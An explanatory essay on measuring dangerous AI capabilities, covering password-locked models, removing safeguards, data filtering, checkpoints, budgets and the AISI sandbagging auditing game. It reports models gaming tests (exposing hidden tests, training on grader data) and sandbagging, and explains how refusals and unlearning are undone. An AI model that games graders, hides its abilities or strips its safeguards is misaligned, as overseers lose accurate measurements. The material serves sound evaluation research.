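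A floor applies only to actors who could have used the method that produced it. If a model breaks into a simulated network after expert engineers have spent a month on its scaffold, the result is a floor for groups with similar engineers. If it succeeds with a one-paragraph prompt and a bare terminal, the floor applies to almost anyone with access to the model, and better-equipped groups can probably do more.

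A weakened variant also shows how much a conclusion depends on the ability it assumes. For example, the company needs a model to find half of the security flaws in its code. If the model finds 70% with the evaluators' prompts and 30% with the prompts that staff usually write, the company can drop its human review only if the staff learn to prompt like the evaluators. If the model found 60% with the staff's usual prompts, their skill would matter much less.

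A weakened model can also serve as a control. If evaluators know that a model lacks some knowledge, they can check whether it scores lower on their test. If models with and without the relevant biology knowledge get the same score on a biology test, the test isn't measuring that knowledge.

### Ability and willingness

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words like a professional translator, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. This definition of possession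 is narrower than C(a, b), which also counts whatever the actor could gain by fine-tuning.

A model may fail to exhibit an ability because it refuses. If w is the share of requests that the model attempts and q is the share of those attempts that succeed, its score is

S = w × q

A model can score 10% by attempting every request and succeeding at 10% of them, or by attempting only 10% of requests and always succeeding. An attacker who gets past the refusals gains nothing with the first model, which never refuses, but gains a fully capable assistant with the second.

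The main candidates for a weakened variant differ in which of these factors they lower:

| Variant | What it lowers | Main weakness as a low end |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting without tools | The ability the model can show, but not the ability in its weights | Refusals may still affect the score |
| Smaller or earlier model | Usually ability; willingness may go up or down | It may not be weaker at this particular task |
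| Model trained on filtered data | Ability that depends on the missing knowledge | The model may be able to look the knowledge up |
| Model with knowledge removed after training | Access to the knowledge, often reversibly | Further training may bring the knowledge back |
| Released model with its safeguards | Mostly willingness | A low score says little about ability |

Plain prompting is the easiest weakened variant to defend, because any actor could write the prompt, so the lower bound holds by definition. Evaluators should use a helpful-only model if they want to lower only ability. They should also word the prompt carefully, because its tone can lower a score, as can the help it leaves out. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

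### The released model with its safeguards

The released model is the most convenient weakened variant because it already exists. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how removing safeguards changes released models. It tested Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

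The researchers estimated ability with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are benign, so models rarely refuse them. The scoring program also took whichever of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability, even if the model would have refused in a full reply. The researchers estimated willingness by counting how often each model complied with openly dangerous requests, including 283 about biological weapons.

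The biology results below compare the released models with versions the team trained further to remove refusals. The last column is accuracy multiplied by compliance, using the rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Product, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 1%, 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0%, 53% |
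| Llama 3.3 70B | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 15%, 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 3%, 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 51%, 45% | 74%, 51% | 38%, 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75%, 75% | 43%, 98% | 32%, 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84%, 84% | 21%, 92% | 18%, 77% |

For every model in the table except the smallest Qwen, accuracy stayed the same and compliance rose sharply. As released, Llama 3.1 8B complied with almost none of the dangerous biology requests, although it answered 73% of the benign questions correctly. A different method of removing refusals, which edits the weights without training, raised its compliance to 98%. An evaluator could have mistaken the original refusals for inability, as with the released gpt-oss model's score of 0 on biological threats.

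The smallest Qwen model, by contrast, became less accurate and complied less often after the extra training, so the version "without safeguards" was the weaker of the two. Training also made answers worse in ways that the multiple-choice test didn't detect. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the rated quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell from 93% to 70% after training, but only to 92% after the weight edit. Matching multiple-choice scores before and after safeguards are removed therefore don't rule out damage from the removal.

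Dombrowski and colleagues call the product of accuracy and compliance "effective dangerous capability", and the change in it after removal is the safety gap. For Llama 3.1 405B, the gap is about 65 percentage points. The product looks like w × q, but the two factors come from different questions. The quantity of interest is

P(complies and is correct) = P(complies) × P(correct, given that it complies)

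with both probabilities measured on dangerous requests. The toolkit replaces the last one with accuracy on benign questions. The researchers warn that if models are worse at dangerous questions, the product overstates their capability. If Llama 3.1 405B gave correct answers to only 40% of the dangerous requests it complied with, its figure after removal would be 32% instead of 68%.

Guessing inflates the product too. A model with no knowledge would get about 25% of four-option questions right, so if it complied fully, its product would be about 25%. Some guessing strategies do much better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy of 57% is only 11 points higher.

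The large changes in compliance are better supported than the exact products, but they come from two model families with fairly ordinary safeguards. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, adds that the study used small datasets and only two removal methods, so other methods might reveal more.

### Smaller and earlier models

The same results give some support for using a smaller model as a weakened variant. Biology accuracy rose with model size, from 57% to 85% in the Llama family and from 51% to 84% in the Qwen family. Llama's cybersecurity accuracy also rose, from 36% to 62%.

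With the safeguards in place, however, the smallest Qwen looked more dangerous than the largest. Its product was 38%, compared with 18% for the 72-billion-parameter model, because it complied far more often. Without the safeguards, the order matched the models' accuracy, at 23% and 77%. Evaluators who compare models of different sizes should therefore remove refusals from both or score only the attempts.

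An earlier model isn't always weaker either. Llama 3.1 70B scored 83% on the biology questions, and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 82%. As released, the earlier model also complied with 39% of the dangerous biology requests, compared with 18% for the later one. An evaluator who chose the earlier model as the weakened variant because of its age would have had a model that was about as capable as its successor and more willing to comply with dangerous requests.

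### Models that never saw the material

A model trained without the dangerous material makes a cleaner control. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model's data was unfiltered. The strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list of 6,178 linked to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The models had the same design and amount of training, so the missing documents are the most likely cause of any large difference in biology scores.

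O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the test harder to game. They dropped 405 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, which three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, and kept 868. For a second version, with 1,076 questions, they left the options out of the prompt and compared the probability the model assigned to each answer.

| Test | Full data | Strictest filter | Guessing |
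|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 868 questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Options hidden, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |

The filtered model kept about 58% of the full model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice test, but none when the options were hidden. The question sets differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows why a control is useful. An evaluator with only the multiple-choice result might conclude that filtering had mostly failed.

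The number of questions also affects whether a test can detect the deficit. With 868 questions, the multiple-choice gap of 7.6 points has a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points, assuming the two models' answers are independent. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 13.5 points, so the evaluator could easily miss the difference.

The filtered model might also have scored lower because its training data included fewer exam-style biology questions, making it worse at the format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing those on dangerous biology. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained. This makes missing knowledge a better explanation than unfamiliarity with the format.

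Filtering lowered ability in one subject, but the average score on four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. A model with a slightly looser filter even beat the unfiltered model on LAMBADA, a reading test, by 54% to 47%. The ordering assumption therefore holds, at most, for the filtered subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to weaken their filtered models further by training them on synthetic documents with false information about biological threats, but this often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. Evaluators should therefore measure the effect of a handicap before they rely on it.

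Filtering seems to have little effect on a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, their models were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a few documents, while a tendency to comply doesn't require precise knowledge.

### When the skill survives the handicap

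A filtered model can still use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a passage and apply it.

Filtered models are poor weakened variants for any system with web search. If the real system can look up papers and the dangerous skill is combining their findings, a filtered variant with the same search tool may perform almost as well as the ordinary model. If the evaluators also remove the search tool, any drop in the score may come from losing the tool rather than from the filter. They should first run the filtered model with the reference material and check whether it is any weaker on the task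 they care about.

Cost is another obstacle. The computing contract for the team's pretraining runs cost $476,000, and the resulting models were not competitive with other open models of similar size. Training a second, filtered version of a frontier model would cost far more, which may be why OpenAI instead compared gpt-oss with o4-mini to judge the effect of filtering.

### Removing knowledge after training

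Removing knowledge from a finished model takes much less compute than filtering its training data, but the effect is less stable. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of a chosen subject. The two methods suppressed biology knowledge to a similar degree until the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The effect of circuit breaking then quickly faded, while the filtered models' biology scores did not improve.

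The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers note that stronger attacks might recover more of the knowledge, but the result suggests that filtering kept it out of the models, while circuit breaking mainly blocked access to it. Che and colleagues' results on unlearned models, some of which regained almost all of their biology score, suggest the same.

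Evaluators who fine-tune every model before a test, even on harmless material, could therefore restore the knowledge in their own control. One advantage of circuit breaking is that it stopped models from using biology passages in the prompt. But no model, even with both defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. A variant with knowledge removed is a reasonable low end for a fixed set-up, but it shouldn't stand in for a model that lacks the knowledge.

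### Reporting results before and after safeguards

When a released model scores low, readers need to know whether it couldn't do the task or refused to. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should publish results for the model both without and with its safeguards. The results without safeguards show what an attacker might get by stealing the model or successfully jailbreaking it, and adding the results with safeguards shows what they prevent.

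A developer with both results would make different decisions than a developer with only one. The developer might safely release a model that has little dangerous ability and weak refusals, but would need better safeguards for a more capable successor. If a model is highly capable but refuses reliably, the developer could offer restricted access but should keep the weights private.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four older models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% on WMDP's chemistry questions. In a separate test, GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and o1 with 10 to 15%. Both models would have exceeded a limit of 60% accuracy, but only GPT-4o would have needed stronger safeguards before restricted release. The compliance test had 39 questions, so a 13% compliance rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 27%. The researchers had no helpful-only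 versions of the models, and treated accuracy on the benign questions as a lower bound on ability.

One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety. If the unprotected model can't do the dangerous task, its refusal rate doesn't matter yet. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate shows whether the safeguards will be ready for a stronger model. That is a good reason to collect both results, though it has more to do with planning the next release than with the safety of this one. A helpful-only version also creates a security risk, because someone could steal it.

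Labels don't reliably distinguish versions with safeguards from versions without them. Bowen and colleagues point out that some Llama 3.1 models Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. A developer should therefore report the refusal rate next to every score. Comparing results with and without safeguards measures the safeguards' effect, but evaluators still need low and high estimates to bound the model's ability.

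### Calibrating with a known hidden ability

Evaluators can use control models that lack certain knowledge to test whether an evaluation detects a deficit. They also need to know whether their elicitation can find an ability that is present but hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could measure the hidden ability by using the password, then try to recover it without the password.

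The share that a method recovers is

R = (E − W) / (K − W)

where W is the score without the password, K is the score with it, and E is the score after elicitation without it. If a model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

The locked models covered programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code, and multiple-choice questions. Training on good demonstrations worked best. A single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while the multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. The trained models scored nearly as well as they did with the password on every task except code criticism, where a large gap remained. The researchers think the models' hidden skill at that task was beyond what the demonstrations could teach.

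Poor demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' hidden ability, however many the researchers used. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but usually stayed well below their own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise if a model surpassed the human experts who write the demonstrations.

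Evaluators may have demonstrations for only part of a dangerous subject. In the experiments, training on one area often unlocked others, even when each area had a different password. Training on a subject outside the locked areas was not very effective. Harmless training material may therefore fail to bring out a dangerous skill if it is too different from the dangerous subject.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to recover the hidden ability without demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism when the model's visible performance was good enough to produce some successes. It did worse in mathematics, where visible performance was very poor, and it failed when the locked model produced random text, because reinforcement learning can't reward correct answers that the model never produces.

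O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025), in which fine-tuning on a few examples was particularly effective at bringing out hidden abilities. That agrees with the password results, but a method that works on a simple lock won't necessarily work on other kinds of hidden ability. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later.

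Real hidden abilities may also be harder to recover, since the locked models had been trained specifically in the skills they hid. The experiments didn't cover tools, or developers who deliberately make a model resist fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor test of prompting methods, because they didn't try to protect the models against jailbreaks. A recovery rate of 80% therefore doesn't justify dividing a real model's score by 0.8. But if a method recovers only 40% of a known ability, evaluators have good reason not to treat the score it gets from another model as a ceiling.

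## Running both ends: checkpoints, budgets and scoring rules

After choosing the variants, evaluators still have to decide which checkpoint (saved copy of the model) to test, how many tokens and attempts to allow, and which runs count as successes. Each decision can shift the upper or lower bound by more than sampling noise does. If the weakened variant is also an early checkpoint with a small token budget, and the optimistic variant is a late one with a large budget, evaluators can't tell which difference caused the gap between their results.

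### Which checkpoint to test

Developers often test checkpoints before the release version exists, because red-teaming and human trials take long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several checkpoints with full safety training, several helpful-only ones, and the final release candidate. Some did better on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and others on cyber or autonomy. Anthropic took what it calls a conservative approach and counted every score from any checkpoint, so many of its dangerous-capability results come from the highest-scoring checkpoint.

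Using the best score from any checkpoint on each test protects against late training that lowers a score without removing the ability. If an early checkpoint scores 60% and the release candidate 45%, someone who steals the weights might be able to recover the difference. But the best scores on different tests may come from different checkpoints, so together they may not describe any single model. For a risk that requires both biology and hacking, evaluators should also report each checkpoint's scores on both.

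In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the highest score on each automated biology test as an estimate of the model's "capabilities ceiling". However, the highest score is still only a lower bound on what the tested model can do. If it came from an earlier checkpoint, it may not even be a lower bound for the released model, which could have lost some of the skill.

For that model's red-teaming and human uplift trials, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint. It compared automated scores and concluded that this version was about as capable as the released model in the ways that mattered for risk. The precision of such a comparison depends on the number of trials. If two checkpoints each succeed about 40% of the time and evaluators run 50 trials of each, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points. Evaluators would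 need roughly 385 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September. Refusals lowered scores in red-teaming and in some automated biology tests, so several of the reported scores come from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint used as a stand-in. That checkpoint also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though Anthropic believes this didn't significantly affect its conclusions.

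The experts who worked with the helpful-only version found that it made scaling errors of an order of magnitude and guessed some figures for yield and dose. Anthropic cites such weaknesses as a reason the model can't replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic adds that they may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the released one, in which case the red-teaming underestimated the released model's capabilities. The automated tests for the same threshold used the final version, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the red-teaming alone.

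The card is also inconsistent about which version Anthropic tested. Anthropic writes in the summary of its risk findings that it ran all the evaluations on the final snapshot, but in the biology section it describes using the earlier one. Someone who read only the summary would attribute some results to the wrong version.

### The dispute over o1

OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024. In its system card, o1 often scored lower than its predecessor, o1-preview. When people asked why, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. He wrote that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

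In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi objected that many of the tests in OpenAI's o1 system card had not been run on o1. Some scores were so low that he doubted OpenAI had properly elicited the capabilities of even the earlier checkpoint it had tested. Roon defended OpenAI, saying that progress was so rapid that it had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model is not dangerous rather than to show off its abilities.

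That defence has a problem, because certifying that a model is safe requires an upper bound on its risks, and OpenAI's card described its results as a lower bound on potential risks. If Roon was right that the released model was better, the earlier checkpoint's scores were lower bounds for that reason too. They could have supported an upper bound only if OpenAI had also estimated how much the model improved between the two versions.

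OpenAI rated o1 "low" risk for cybersecurity and autonomy, and "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. thezvi suspected some of the "low" ratings should have been "medium", but would have been surprised if any should have been "high". He was more worried that the same mistakes could lead a developer to rate a later, more dangerous model "medium".

METR also tested o1, and thezvi assumed that METR had the final version. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model misused its tools. A newer checkpoint would not have fixed all of these, since METR lacked information about the tool formats used in o1's training. OpenAI could still have resolved much of the dispute by repeating the automated tests on the released model and publishing both sets of scores.

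### Why the best of several scores is too high

If evaluators test several checkpoints and report the best result, they tend to pick one that was lucky. Suppose five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 40%, and evaluators run 50 independent trials of each. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 6.9 percentage points. The highest of five independent scores is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the true rate, so

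expected best score ≈ 40% + 1.16 × 6.9% ≈ 48%

More checkpoints make the bias worse, and more trials reduce it:

| Trials per checkpoint | Expected best of 5 | Expected best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48% | 51% |
| 200 | 44% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 42% | 42% |

This error is on the cautious side for the high end of a bracket but not for the low end. If evaluators calculate a one-sided 95% lower limit for each of the five checkpoints and report the highest, that limit has about a 23% chance of exceeding the true rate. Using 99% limits reduces the chance to about 5%.

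The bias can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model is no more capable than a reference model it has already judged safe. The developer tests five checkpoints of the reference model and reports the best score, but tests only one checkpoint of the new model. With 50 trials per checkpoint, a reference model with a true rate of 40% would score about 48%, so a new model with a true rate of 45% would probably look weaker.

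Evaluators can remove the bias by choosing the best checkpoint from the first round and then scoring it on fresh trials. In the example with five equal checkpoints, the fresh score would average 40%. If one checkpoint really is better, the fresh trials will still reflect its advantage.

A model can introduce the same bias within a single task. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes gave a stable median of about 7.58. A grader who accepted the model's best time would be rewarding luck. The grader could avoid this by timing the final code again several times.

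### Setting the token budget

AISI uses very different budgets depending on what it wants to measure. To track progress over time, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates models' time horizons on a suite of self-contained cyber tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

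AISI keeps that budget small so that it can compare models, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Even under this cap, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. The capped results should therefore serve only as the low end of a bracket.

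AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its simulated networks, and scores were still rising at that limit. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint it tested completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with 16.

Some of the averages are less certain at larger budgets. For Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5, AISI averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five runs up to 100 million. A change in one of these models' averages near 10 million tokens may therefore reflect the different set of runs rather than the extra tokens.

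Giving a model more compute doesn't always improve its score. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 55.1% at low effort to 61.1% at medium and 65.4% at maximum. But on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, it scored 62.7% at high effort and only 59.5% at maximum. Evaluators should therefore try several effort settings to find the high end of a model's performance.

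A model can also have a smaller budget than its evaluators think. Anthropic found a bug that limited models' context (the text they can consider at once) to 200,000 tokens, when some could handle a million. It reran the affected tests for Opus 4.6, and the results did not change its earlier decisions.

The scaffold affects how well a model uses its budget. On a task that required making a piece of code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one as equivalent to 40 hours, so changing the scaffold moved the model from just below the eight-hour threshold to well above the 40-hour one.

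An attacker can use tokens on one long run or several short ones. If a run of 100 million tokens has a 30% chance of success and a run of 10 million has a 5% chance, ten short runs use no more tokens than the long one and have about a 40% chance of at least one success. But if the attack always needs more than 10 million tokens, the short runs will all fail. Evaluators should therefore set a total token budget and test more than one way of dividing it.

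### What ten runs can show

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed it in 6 of 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals are wide:

| Checkpoint | Completed runs | Success rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7 to 65% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26 to 88% |

Any true success rate from 26 to 65% would be consistent with both results. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small samples, gives about a 37% chance of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two checkpoints were equally good. The doubling from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself.

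Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on industrial control systems, provides better evidence. The first checkpoint could not complete it, but the newer one succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, the first time any model had done so. AISI had warned that the earlier failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. If evaluators had treated that failure as an upper bound, the newer checkpoint would soon have exceeded it.

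For a decision, the width of the intervals matters more than which checkpoint is better. If a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds at least half the time, both intervals include that threshold, so neither result settles whether the safeguards are needed. If the threshold is 5%, both intervals are entirely above it, so both checkpoints need them. An attacker who makes five independent attempts with the first checkpoint would have about a 29% chance of at least one success if its success rate is at the bottom of its interval, and more than 99% if it is at the top.

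Narrowing the intervals would take a lot of compute. At a true rate of 30%, evaluators would need about 80 runs for a margin of ten percentage points either way, and at 100 million tokens each, those runs could take 8 billion tokens. Counting completed steps gives more information per run. But ten runs of 32 steps are not 320 independent trials, because a model that gets stuck on one step may never reach the rest.

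### Scoring runs in which the model cheats

METR also estimates time horizons, usually for a success rate of 50% and on software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to an entire day. Evaluators can fit a curve to the results, such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is only a quarter of the 50% horizon, so METR's usual figures and AISI's are not directly comparable.

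GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent scaffold, so its 50% horizon depended on how METR scored cheating runs. The estimate was 11.3 hours if they counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The lowest and highest estimates are at least log₂(270 / 11.3), or about 4.6, doublings apart, whereas the confidence interval around the lowest, 5 to 40 hours, spans three doublings. AISI estimates that horizons on METR's software tasks have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, progress from the lowest estimate to the highest would take about 19 months.

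METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depends so heavily on how METR detects and treats cheating. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. But counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

For an ordinary success rate, the first and last rules also give a range. Suppose a model has s honest successes and c cheating runs out of n. If the evaluators have caught all the cheating, its success rate without cheating would have been between s/n and (s + c)/n. With 40 honest successes, 20 cheating runs and 40 failures, the range is 40% to 60%. Discarding the cheating runs gives 50%, which is a good estimate only if the model would have solved those tasks about as often as the others. A model may cheat more often on the tasks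 it finds hardest, and discarding the cheating runs would then make it look too capable.

When a model succeeds at nearly every task in a suite, the scoring of a single disputed run can greatly change its time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 50 tasks that each take a person eight hours, and β is 1. With 25 successes, the horizon is eight hours, and one more success adds only about 40 minutes. With 48 successes, the horizon is 192 hours, and one more success raises it to 392.

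The scoring rule hardly matters when a test has many questions and little cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrects the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research. A better detection method found nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

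For Mythos Preview, Anthropic instead excluded the flagged runs from the final scores. In one test, the model had moved a calculation outside the timed section of the program. In another, it had found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Staff checked every top-scoring run by hand. Anyone comparing these scores with METR's or Sonnet 4.6's would need to know that the rules differed.

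The right scoring rule also depends on the risk being evaluated. One of Sol's methods was to expose a task's hidden tests by concealing exploits in its intermediate submissions. This is direct evidence of some skill at exploiting software, but it doesn't show that Sol could have written the software the task asked for. The same run could therefore count as a success in an evaluation of hacking and as a failure in an evaluation of research ability.

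Evaluators can sometimes avoid the choice by fixing the loophole and running the task again. They should also check the instructions, because METR believes the exact wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### What to fix before testing and report afterwards

Evaluators who choose among these options after seeing the results can pick the ones that favor the answer they want. Three checkpoints, three token budgets and three rules for scoring cheating give 27 possible headline scores for one test. Evaluators can prevent this by writing down their choices in advance and publishing enough detail for others to see how different choices would have changed the score.

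| Setting | Fix before testing | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Which ones to test, and how to choose between them | Every checkpoint's score, and how each differs from the released model |
| Best results | How many fresh trials to run on the winner | The original score and the fresh one |
| Budget | Total tokens, tokens per run, effort settings and scaffold | Scores at several budgets, and whether they were still rising at the limit |
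| Attempts | Runs per task, and whether the average or best run counts | Successes and total runs, with a confidence interval |
| Cheating | What counts, how to detect it and how to score it | Flagged runs for each task, and the score under each rule |
| Faults | Which bugs justify a rerun | Each bug, the runs it affected, and the scores before and after |

Evaluators should use the same scoring rule at both ends of the bracket, and the same budget unless the variants are meant to differ in budget. When they have to change the plan because a tool breaks or a model finds an unexpected loophole, they should report the score under both the original plan and the new one.

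Outside testers should also disclose who could stop them from publishing. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

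## Checking whether the model is hiding what it can do

An optimistic variant provides a ceiling only if its extra training, tools and attempts bring out the ability that the evaluators want to bound. They may fail to do so if the model is sandbagging, which means performing below its true capability on an evaluation. In a hypothetical example, a model can complete 70% of a suite of intrusion tasks but sandbags and completes only 20%. The evaluators remove its refusals, give it better tools and allow more attempts, and its score rises to 30%. Their bracket is therefore 20% to 30%, below a threshold of 50%. The low end is still a valid floor, because the model did complete those tasks, but the ceiling is 40 percentage points too low.

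Evaluators can't detect the mistake from the two scores. Both variants come from the same model, so both scores leave out the hidden ability, and the narrow gap between them makes the estimate look precise. Extra attempts help most when a model fails by chance, but a sandbagging model may fail for the same reason every time. Comparing a new model with a stronger reference model can also mislead, because a new model that holds back will score below the reference and appear to be covered by the earlier assessment.

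*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several reasons a model might underperform on tests. The model might do so strategically, to avoid restrictions. Its developer might cause it by accident, through unlearning that only hides knowledge or training that stops open refusals but leaves the model giving poor answers. A dishonest developer might also train a model to do badly on safety tests. Sandbagging therefore doesn't require the model to have a plan, and any of these causes would make the estimated ceiling on its capabilities too low.

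### The UK AISI auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic used a game to test whether evaluators could catch sandbagging. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. A blue team of similar size had to judge which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made the models. The blue team could compare each model with a small trusted one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not with the other four.

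Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Both were password-locked versions of the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each imitated the small trusted model unless the prompt contained its password. Cedar sandbagged on many kinds of task, and Oak only on capture-the-flag hacking challenges.

The other three models were benign, but the red team had made them look odd. Baobab overused double negatives and, like Oak, repeated the options in multiple-choice questions. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small trusted model with extra layers that did nothing, so it appeared much larger than it was.

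The tests covered reasoning, code completion, hacking challenges, difficult science questions, and noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every benign model, with clear evidence for each accusation.

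| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Blue team's probability, without training | Blue team's probability, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team classified only Oak correctly. It accused all three benign models of sandbagging and recommended deploying only Cedar. Its success with Oak was partly luck, because its strongest suspicion, at 92%, was about the reasoning test, on which Oak was not sandbagging. It put the probability of sandbagging on the hacking challenges at 75%.

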